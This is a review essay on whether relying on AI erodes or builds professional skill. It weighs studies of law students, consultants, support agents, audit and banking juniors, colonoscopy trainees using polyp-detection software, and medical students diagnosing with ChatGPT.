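This is good evidence that AI doesn't always harm understanding, but the second memo is a flawed measure of unaided performance. Students could consult their first memo while writing it, so the AI group still had a document that Gemini had helped to write. Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the AI group's advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped students understand the law better. He may be right, but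 students who copied the rule from a better memo would produce the same pattern. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test, and on those the researchers reported no harm from AI but didn't report a benefit. Six questions could also miss a moderate difference in either direction.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the students without AI had too little time to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages, the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and these students used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. He thinks this average shows they had enough time, but it could also mean that many were running out of time. If so, AI helped partly by relieving time pressure, which junior lawyers also face.

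The result conflicts less with Shen and Tamkin's than it first appears to, because the programmers in their study had less incentive to learn. The Minnesota researchers told students to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, and paid them more for doing well. An associate who follows that procedure may well learn more with AI than without it, but the trial can't show how many associates would follow it when tired or rushed.

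The students had also completed at least a year of law school. They were learning a new topic with reasoning skills they already had, so the trial doesn't show whether someone could acquire those skills while relying on AI. Schwarcz says the biggest risk is to long-term skill development, and that there are still no data on it. He bans AI for his first-year students, gives them closed-book exams, and wants law schools to teach AI use in the second and third years.

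In the last task, students with weak memos improved them with Gemini, while those with strong memos tended to make them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that blurred their meaning, which would mean that even people who have just written a good analysis can fail to notice AI damaging it. Some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, because a memo that scores very high partly by luck will probably score lower next time. Everyone revised with AI, so the study has no comparison group to rule this out.

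### Smaller intakes and credited hours

American firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 new graduates in 2025, 538 (7.5 percent) fewer than the year before. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) connects the fall with AI, but the numbers alone don't establish the cause. Large firms choose many recruits well before graduation, so the 2025 figure partly reflects earlier decisions. The Australian firm MinterEllison told the Australian Financial Review that it was cutting its graduate intake partly because AI is changing its business (Neely, *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*, 2026).

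Other firms are paying for novices to practise with AI. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that the American firm lets first-year associates count about 400 hours a year spent learning AI tools towards their 1,900-hour target, although clients don't pay for those hours. The firm has extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. At the $500 rate from the billing example, 400 hours would be worth $200,000 per associate, if the associate could otherwise have billed them all. Karabin (2025) describes Latham & Watkins as similarly willing to give up short-term revenue.

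The Law Gazette reports that associates spend some of this time testing tools and writing prompts for client projects. That should make them better at using AI, but Roberts and Wilkins point out that people can learn AI skills in weeks or months, while legal judgment takes years. Time spent on prompts can also leave less time for contracts. Ropes & Gray (2025) says the scheme includes simulations, which could teach legal judgment if associates have to work through a realistic matter and get feedback. The firm's description of how associates use the hours doesn't show whether they can review a contract unaided.

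Clients that don't want to pay for a beginner's hours may not wait for firms to adapt, because they can now do some of the work themselves with AI. LawFuel reports that AT&T has moved thousands of hours of law firm work to an in-house AI unit of roughly 38 people, and that the company plans to cut its list of national firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20. The same article reports that 70 percent of in-house lawyers expect their outside firms to become more productive with AI, but only 6 percent think most of their firms have done so.

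### Responsibility for AI-written filings

Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, even if a junior or an AI drafted it. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a civil filing certifies that its legal arguments have a reasonable basis. Professional conduct rules also require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that juniors meet their obligations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists more recent guidance from the American Bar Association and several states, which directs lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients.

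Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, and blaming a junior hasn't been a reliable defence. Midwest Frontier AI describes a Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for an AI-related failure in 2023 and was temporarily suspended. In Australia, a senior barrister apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case.

A first-year associate can catch an invented case by looking it up. It takes more skill to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, or that a plausible contract clause leaves the client exposed. Roberts and Wilkins expect AI's errors to become subtler as the models improve, so checking would require more judgment just as juniors got less practice. The duty to supervise gives firms a reason to want lawyers with that judgment, but it doesn't require firms to train them.

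### Did document review teach much?

Jamie Ng, a partner at Ashurst Perkins Coie, points out that AI is increasingly good at the work firms have relied on to train juniors (Ng (2026), in *If AI does the junior work*). Roberts and Wilkins argue that automating this work removes the process that produces expert lawyers. But they concede that nobody has shown that reading documents overnight in a warehouse is a good way to learn to recognise privileged material, let alone that associates need years of it.

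These views are compatible if associates learn a lot from their first few reviews and little from the fiftieth, as Ericsson's observation about routine work would predict. In that case, the associate in the billing example loses much less than 90 hours' worth of learning, as long as the remaining 10 hours include reading actual contracts. A firm could test this by giving the same unmarked documents to associates with a little review experience and associates with a lot, all working without AI. If the experienced group did no better, firms could stop justifying bulk review as training.

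Some of what juniors picked up from document review looks fairly easy to teach directly. A firm could give recruits old documents that experts have already checked for privilege, have them mark the privileged items by hand, and compare their answers with the experts'. It could do the same with contracts that contain known problems. AI might also help explain the law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 contracts professors wrote 40 typical questions and their own answers. When they then compared anonymous answers, they preferred the AI's to their colleagues' about 75 percent of the time. The study didn't measure what students learned from the answers. *AI Cosmos* (2026) measured learning among 131 students preparing for the bar exam, but all three groups studied with AI, so it can't show whether they would have learned more without AI.

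Research and drafting need more protection, because a junior who starts from a finished memo may never practise building an argument from the sources. Firms could require juniors to write a short analysis without AI before they see the AI's version, and have a partner discuss the differences with them. This would take partners' time as well as juniors'.

Judging what a particular client needs is probably the hardest skill to teach with exercises. Whether a clause is acceptable depends on how much risk the client will take, how badly each side wants the deal and what the other side has conceded before. Roberts and Wilkins argue that real consequences also focus attention in a way simulations may not, and note that airline pilots have to serve as co-pilots first. A junior lawyer's closest equivalent is sitting in on a live negotiation. A firm can let juniors attend without charging the client,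 but it then pays for hours that used to bring in $500 each.

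## Analysts and support staff when the AI is switched off

The Minnesota law students could consult a memo that AI had helped them write, which made it hard to tell how much they had learned. Two studies at large companies examined what staff could do once the AI was unavailable. Management consultants who had used ChatGPT for data science knew no more about the subject afterwards than colleagues who had done similar tasks without it. But customer-support agents who had worked with AI suggestions for a few months stayed faster even when the software failed.

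### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran at Boston Consulting Group in March and April 2024. They gave consultants data-science tasks outside their normal work. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. Half were given GPT-4 and brief training in it. The other half learned to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Nearly 1,000 consultants signed up, and 487 finished.

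Each consultant did two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to clean and combine two sets of customer data in Python. The statistics task was to check an analysis of mortgage data, and the prediction task was to make forecasts from football results. The researchers designed all three so that GPT-4 would get them wrong if the consultant simply handed them over. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group's average fell below the data scientists' average.

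| Task | Consultants without AI | Consultants with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below | 14 points below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below | 17 |

Everyone then answered five questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python or how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The AI group did about the same as the others on three questions, 5 points better on one and 7.5 points worse on another. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

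The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that helps its wearer lift more but has to come off at the end of the day. They wrote in Fortune (2024) that the consultants were "not genuinely 'reskilled.'" But BCG asked whether generative AI could help workers expand their capabilities and answered "an unequivocal yes", which is true only while they have the AI.

The trial doesn't show that AI stopped anyone from learning. Nobody asked the consultants these questions beforehand, so we don't know how much either group learned. The consultants without AI spent up to three hours struggling with the tasks, yet scored no better than the AI group. This would be never-skilling only if they had learned something the AI group missed, as the programmers without AI did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The test was also poor at detecting differences between the groups. On one question, 91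 percent of the group without AI answered correctly, which left little room for anyone to do better.

One result weakly suggests that consultants learned something by working without AI. On one machine-learning question, consultants without AI who had done the prediction task scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't. Consultants with AI got no such benefit from the task. The other questions showed no clear pattern like this, so the result may be due to chance.

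A clearer result is that consultants who had used GPT-4 became more confident, by 5 to 10 points, that it could solve four problems it almost always gets wrong. This is a concern for employers that want juniors to check AI output, because a few hours of successful use seems to have made the consultants less suspicious of the AI without making them any better at data science.

### Support agents during outages

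*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers a much longer period of AI use. It followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave 1,636 of the agents an AI assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't yet.

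The assistant ran on GPT-3, a much weaker model than the one the consultants used. Its developer had trained it further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats. It suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and on average they followed 38 percent of suggestions.

Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents gained little in speed and did slightly worse in quality. New agents with AI resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This is performance with AI help, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond avoided calling it a learning curve because the agents might only have been following suggestions.

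The AI assistant sometimes failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, leaving agents to work without it. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month finished chats hardly any faster than they had before getting the AI. After three months, they were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the AI closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored it, even after months of access.

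This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from an AI assistant at work, but it is weaker than a randomised trial, and the estimates were noisy. Outages were rare and didn't necessarily happen at random, so chats during them may have been easier or harder than usual. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, and a short chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved. Agents who followed the AI's suggestions may also have already been keener to learn.

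A newer trial supports the finding that weaker agents gain most while they have the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The AI diagnosed the customer's issue and proposed a solution, and agents responded faster. Customer ratings rose most for the agents whose ratings had been lowest and fell for those whose ratings had been highest. The researchers left long-run learning and deskilling to future work, so we can't tell from this trial whether the outage result would hold at Alibaba.

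### Why the support agents may have kept more

The consultants used GPT-4 for at most three hours. At the typical rate of 2.4 chats an hour, a full-time support agent would have had more than a thousand conversations in three months. Length of exposure is the best-supported explanation for why the two studies' results differ, because the support agents had also gained little from the AI after one month.

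The support agents also got feedback quickly. If a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips, for example, the AI might suggest asking which version of the software they have, because the answer depends on it. The agent sends the question, sees within moments that the reply narrows down the problem, and may ask it unprompted next time. The consultants, by contrast, handed in a whole analysis that the researchers graded later.

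Quick feedback on small steps might also explain why the support agents who followed the AI most closely seemed to learn the most, while programmers who let AI write or debug their code did badly on Shen and Tamkin's quiz. An agent who copies a good reply has at least read it, and will probably need a similar one the same week.

The support agents were also learning better ways to do a job they already knew, whereas many consultants were looking at code they could barely read. The tests differed too. The agents did their ordinary work during the outages, while the consultants answered general questions about data science. Asking the consultants to clean another dataset without AI might have revealed some skill that the questions missed.

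These differences would all push the results in the same direction, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference matters. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of research on how people use AI in their jobs, found both outcomes. Many workers took on new tasks without improving their own skills, but others learned by working with the AI in several steps. For example, some software developers learned to check data types in a Python program this way.

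Short experiments could easily miss learning that takes months. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), an October review, lists when researchers measured their results. In one experiment, 117 university students wrote essays with ChatGPT or other support, and the researchers tested their knowledge at the end of the session. Such a test can detect an immediate loss or gain, but not an improvement like the one support agents showed only in their third month.

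### Building models, testing samples and preparing slides

Junior analysts in banking, auditing and consulting get slower feedback than support agents. In banking, they build financial models, format presentations and summarise documents, according to Adams (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*. A simple model forecasts the cash a company will produce and works out what that cash is worth today. The analyst has to choose a growth rate for the company and a discount rate, which reflects risk and the cost of waiting for the money:

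Value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 8 percent, a company that will produce $10 million next year is worth $200 million if it grows 3 percent a year forever, and $333 million if it grows 5 percent. An analyst who has built the model and changed the growth rate by hand knows how much the valuation depends on it, but one who receives only the finished figure of $333 million may not think to ask what growth rate it assumes. Cortez argues more generally, in *The AI-related leadership crisis that’s only five years away*, that analysts who build models manually develop an intuition for when a model is wrong. This is a human-resources executive's opinion rather than a measured result, but the mechanism is plausible.

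An error in a valuation can take years to show, and even then nobody may trace it to a particular assumption. So a junior banker depends on a senior colleague to spot the error and explain it. The outage result is a poor guide to this kind of work, because an AI that drafts the valuation model gives the junior an answer but not the quick feedback that a support agent gets from a customer.

Auditors usually test a sample because they can't check every transaction by hand. A junior might check 60 sales from a ledger of thousands against their supporting records. If three have no delivery record, someone has to decide whether a clerk lost the paperwork or the company invented the sales. Software that tests every sale could give juniors more of these puzzling cases than a sample would. That might be better practice for them, as long as they also see enough ordinary records.

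That decision requires professional scepticism, which the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, describes in its standards as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. The PCAOB also expects auditors to develop competence through education, training and properly supervised experience. Firms still have to decide how much of that experience should be testing by hand.

In consulting, juniors do research and analysis and turn the results into slides. Much of the formatting probably teaches them little, but choosing what a chart shows, and defending it when a manager objects, requires understanding the analysis. Another commentary, Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model*, argues without measurements that repeated research, drafting, testing and reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree) built juniors' judgment, and that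 AI now does more and more of this work.

### Graduate intake in accounting and banking

The Big Four accounting firms all cut their graduate intakes in Britain, according to HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring*. KPMG's intake fell by about a third, from 1,399 in 2023 to 942, and Deloitte's fell from 1,700 to 1,400. EY's fell 11 percent to 1,600 and PwC's 6 percent to 1,500. PwC cut another 200 entry-level jobs in 2025, and its UK chief said technology and the economy were putting graduate hiring under pressure (Fore, 2025).

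PwC UK took on about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, roughly as many as the year before (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). By then its chief, Marco Amitrano, was blaming economic instability and low investment for weak hiring, and he denied that AI would reduce the number of young people the firm hires. He expects hiring across the sector to rise again. Unlike the recruitment count, his explanation and forecast are the views of someone with an interest in attracting recruits and clients.

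By contrast, the chief executive of PwC's American firm said it was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Both statements could be accurate, since the two firms recruit separately. ICAEW's *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026) reported in April that each of the Big Four planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors that year. That would be a large intake, but KPMG, for example, could hire that many and still be well below its 2023 level.

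Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026) reported in June that banks were cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, which is the most dramatic figure for banking but also the least certain. Dong's (董) *全球大行正“达成共识”*, a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg story, attributes the figure to a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, so it is one adviser's statement about the largest cuts, not a count across banks. The partner also thought banks were unlikely to stop hiring juniors altogether, because they need future managing directors. Bank of America still planned to take 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits.

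Davies wrote in *Morning Coffee* in November that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry, even though Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo were using Rogo, an AI tool that builds financial models. At Goldman, as at the technology firms, total headcount is a poor guide to junior hiring. Butcher reports in *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday* that the bank employed 800 fewer people in September 2026 than a year earlier. But its staff grew by 1,300 in the third quarter, when up to 2,500 graduates and other entry-level recruits joined. If all 2,500 joined, the rest of the workforce shrank by about 1,200 in those three months.

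### New training programmes

*How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 all of the Big Four had recently overhauled their British graduate training or were doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Pivot, Adapt Workforce Strategies for AI Era* (2026) reported that PwC has revamped its training in the United States to combine AI skills with older ones such as critical thinking. City AM's *The common sense deficit hitting the City’s professional services firms* reported that EY's American firm said it would spend $100 million to recognise staff who show qualities such as judgment and adaptability. Awards may encourage people to use their judgment, but they don't give new recruits the practice they need to develop it.

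A PwC analysis of 2.4 million American entry-level jobs, cited by Adams, suggests that junior jobs already require more skill. The roles most exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and creativity. But a junior consultant probably always needed more of these skills than a junior warehouse worker, so a difference between roles doesn't show that AI caused a change. The analysis also doesn't measure whether recruits have the skills employers ask for. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who did follow job advertisements over time, found no measurable shift toward requiring senior skills.

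In one of the larger changes, Deloitte planned to replace its three-year graduate audit training in England and Wales from September 2026 with a programme meant to help recruits learn faster, according to ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026). If the new programme also lasts three years, its first recruits will finish in 2029, but Deloitte could test how well they work without AI much sooner.

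## Colonoscopy trainees and AI polyp detection

Hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds precancerous growths during colonoscopies, so researchers can compare detection rates in procedures done without AI. The results so far conflict. In Poland, experienced doctors' unaided detection rates fell after AI was introduced, but trainees who had learned with AI did better in unaided procedures than trainees who had learned without it. In Norway, unaided detection did not clearly change.

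In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent bowel cancer.

The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) gives minimum targets of 35 percent in the United States and 25 percent in Europe. Each percentage-point increase in the rate is associated with about 3 percent fewer cancers in the years after a colonoscopy. The rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people, so it can change even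 if the doctor's skill doesn't.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the live video from a colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. The camera image goes to a second device, where a neural network looks for the shape and structure of polyps. The system draws a green box on the screen around anything suspicious, and the doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it.

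Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials and found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected adenomas in 46.2 percent of procedures with CADe and 38.2 percent without. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer, was about the same (9.0 and 9.3 percent). No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. All five trials measured assisted performance, so they don't show what the trainees learned.

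### Experienced doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced CADe in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before CADe was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures done without it in the three months after. Chance would rarely produce a fall this large (p = 0.0089), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

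If the usual link between detection rates and cancer held, a six-point fall in the detection rate would mean about 20 percent more cancers after colonoscopy. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so the additional adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 procedures done with the AI on, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. Deskilling alone doesn't easily explain this. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34 percent. The shortfall could be partly chance, since the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment. Doctors may also have searched less carefully even with the AI on. But something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection throughout the second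 period.

Workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have withdrawn the camera faster, but the study had no data on withdrawal times. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data an important gap and notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the date determined every later patient's group.

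Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The highest initial rate at any centre, 39.7 percent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while rates that started near 22 percent fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but also suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months, and suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors could regain their focus much sooner than they could regain a lost skill.

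The paper prompted several letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the change "skill reallocation." They argue that doctors who can rely on CADe to spot polyps practise spotting less and put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. This view is reasonable for experienced doctors, who already have the skill, but trainees may never have acquired it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that evidence on trainees remains scarce.

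### Three years of CADe in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had computer-aided detection (CADe) in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of procedures before CADe arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it, while those who had started below 25 percent showed no significant change.

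This is good evidence that unaided detection doesn't inevitably decline, and three years is long enough for forgetting to show. But every doctor had access to CADe, so we don't know whether the better ones would have improved as much without it. Okumura and colleagues also excluded patients examined by novices. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included some of the software's developers. It also mistakenly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

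A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the Japanese doctors found larger adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the rooms without CADe, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that CADe distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial polyps. That is possible, but the researchers matched the patients instead of assigning them at random, so more patients with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without CADe. The trainee trials, which used random assignment, found no such difference in advanced adenomas.

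### Three Polish trainees on each side

Orzeszko and colleagues came closest to testing never-skilling. At one Polish centre, three doctors trained with CADe and three trained conventionally. All six had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then looked back at each doctor's first 1,000 procedures without AI after training.

The doctors who had trained with CADe found adenomas in 35.5 percent of these procedures, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found serrated lesions, another growth that can lead to cancer, in 12.5 percent, compared with 7.1 percent. If CADe caused these differences, trainees learned something from it that they kept after they stopped using it, which is the opposite of never-skilling.

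The study's confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection runs from 2.9 to 7.6 points. It looks precise because it is calculated from 6,000 patients, but the training differed between only six doctors. Even if the training had no effect, the three best detectors would end up in the same group one time in ten, because 2 of the 20 ways to assign six doctors to two groups of three put them together.

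Before any of them used AI, the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had widely different detection rates. The lowest found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 22.0 percent of procedures, and the highest in 46.2 percent. There are 70 ways to form two groups of three from these doctors, leaving one out. In 36 of them, the groups' average rates differ by at least five percentage points. A random split would therefore produce a gap about as large as the Polish one roughly half the time, even with no difference in training.

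That slightly overstates the problem, because each Norwegian doctor had done only about 100 procedures at that stage and some of the spread was due to luck with patients. Luck mattered much less for the Polish doctors, who each did 1,000. After a rough correction for luck, there is still a gap of five points or more over a third of the time. If trainees elsewhere vary as much, a trial would need about 30 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect.

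The Polish trainees may also have had different teachers. Orzeszko and colleagues say several mentors were involved, and cite research in which trainees found more adenomas when their supervisors were good at finding them. They have no record of how many adenomas each trainee found during training, so we can't tell whether the CADe group was ahead early on. The result is encouraging but too weak to show that learning with CADe makes better doctors.

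### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the same 13 endoscopists through three phases to avoid comparing different doctors. The endoscopists worked without computer-aided detection (CADe), then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

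The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. It uses the paper's figures for individual doctors to split the less experienced group by how many procedures each doctor did in the last phase.

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Of these, 4 with at least 80 procedures in the last phase | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% |
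| Of these, 3 with 25 or fewer in the last phase | 24.7% | 31.5% | 17.9% |

As a group, the less experienced doctors appeared to keep more than half of their improvement after CADe was removed, mostly because the mix of doctors and patients had changed. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 procedures between them in the last phase, so they counted for much less in the group's final figure. The other four finished close to where they had started. Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which in this study was associated with finding fewer polyps. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases.

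The confidence interval for the less experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven, so the result doesn't rule out a meaningful change in either direction. The study could have missed an effect as large as the one Orzeszko and colleagues reported.

The study also has no comparison group that never used CADe. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first. If they would normally have improved over that time, an unchanged score could mean that CADe held them back. But some research cited in the paper suggests that trainees' detection levels off after about 300 procedures, in which case they might have improved little even without CADe.

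The Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the study couldn't detect how CADe might help or harm a complete beginner. Altal and colleagues cite research in which trainees missed many adenomas early on and needed about 450 procedures before they missed fewer than a quarter.

The studies also measured different things. An adenoma detection rate includes laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps of any type that the doctor judged to be at least 5 millimetres across. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports that the extra adenomas doctors find with CADe are mostly tiny. The Norwegian measure could therefore miss a loss or gain in doctors' ability to spot them, though it does focus on larger polyps, which matter more to patients.

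Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If regular use makes doctors less attentive when CADe is off, the effect may fade once they stop. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors lost attention more than skill, but nobody has followed the same doctors both during regular use and after they stopped.

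### What trainees could learn from the alerts

A doctor can miss a polyp because it never appears on the screen, for example if it is behind a fold, or because the doctor doesn't recognise it when it does appear. CADe can help only with the second problem. When its green box surrounds a flat patch that a trainee was about to pass over, the trainee gets immediate feedback and may recognise the next one without help. The support agents seem to have learned from their AI's suggestions in a similar way.

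Alerts may also slow trainees down. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that even false alarms can be useful, because trainees have to stop and check them and may develop a habit of looking closely. Doctors who had trained with CADe later took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with eight for the others, which fits this explanation. However, withdrawal times were missing for 38 percent of procedures.

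Ho, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, worry about the opposite habit, that trainees will follow the software instead of learning by exploring. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed alongside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, take this as a sign that doctors wait for the software's cues. They add that current devices don't warn doctors who withdraw too quickly or leave part of the lining unexposed. A trainee could therefore learn to respond to the software's boxes without learning to bring hidden polyps into view.

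Doctors may also pay less attention to alerts as the day goes on. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports that doctors using CADe at a Montreal hospital found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three procedures of the day, but in only 39.9 percent of later ones. Without CADe, the rate stayed at about 40 percent all day. The researchers suspect alert fatigue. If they are right, trainees may learn less from alerts late in a long day of procedures.

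Mis-skilling is also a risk, because some of what CADe marks is harmless. In a Hong Kong trial that Altal and colleagues include in their review, trainees' rate of removing polyps with no potential to become cancer was 52.1 percent with CADe and 35.0 percent without. A trainee who removes whatever the software marks could learn to treat harmless polyps as worth removing. The laboratory report on each polyp could correct this, if trainees read it and compare it with what they saw on the screen.

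## Medical trainees and AI diagnostic advice

A chatbot can diagnose a disease, which medical trainees spend years learning to do, whereas colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen for the doctor to identify. Students diagnose written cases much more accurately with a chatbot's help. Fewer studies have tested trainees afterwards, and these found either a gain or no difference, but most were small and short.

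### How trainees learn to diagnose

Experienced doctors have what educators call illness scripts, mental summaries of who tends to get a disease, how it starts and which findings go with it. Greengrass describes three ways of reaching a diagnosis: recognising a familiar pattern, working through questions that separate one group of diseases from another, or forming several hypotheses and testing them against the evidence. Trainees have few scripts, so they can't rely much on recognition.

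On a hospital ward, a resident normally commits to an answer before hearing the supervisor's. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a complicated fracture near a joint. The resident reads the images, examines the patient, makes a diagnosis and proposes a plan before the attending challenges the reasoning. A test result, an operation or the patient's recovery may later show who was right. The resident has to recall which diagnoses might fit, finds out where their reasoning was weak, and can correct the script for next time.

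When an AI system starts by classifying the fracture and recommending a plan, it does the first step of the resident's work. The resident may then get good at checking answers without learning to produce them. Greengrass thinks this risk could be greatest in ambiguous cases. Trainees need to work through unfamiliar cases to form new scripts, but those are also the cases where they get the most help.

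### Better diagnoses with ChatGPT

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues gave three written cases to 68 students at Marburg University in Germany. For each case, students named their top diagnosis and up to four alternatives. All of them could search the web, and half could also use ChatGPT-4o, which listed five possible diagnoses with a likelihood and a short explanation for each.

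Students who used ChatGPT got the top diagnosis right in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for students without it and 71.6 percent for ChatGPT alone.

The comparison between the groups probably overstates how much ChatGPT helped. The ChatGPT group first answered every case without it. Their average initial confidence was 5.2 out of 10, and the paper reports a gap of 0.06 between their confidence and their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so they must have been right about 46 percent of the time. ChatGPT therefore raised their accuracy by about 31 percentage points, which is still a lot, but the other 14 points of the difference between the groups existed before anyone used it.

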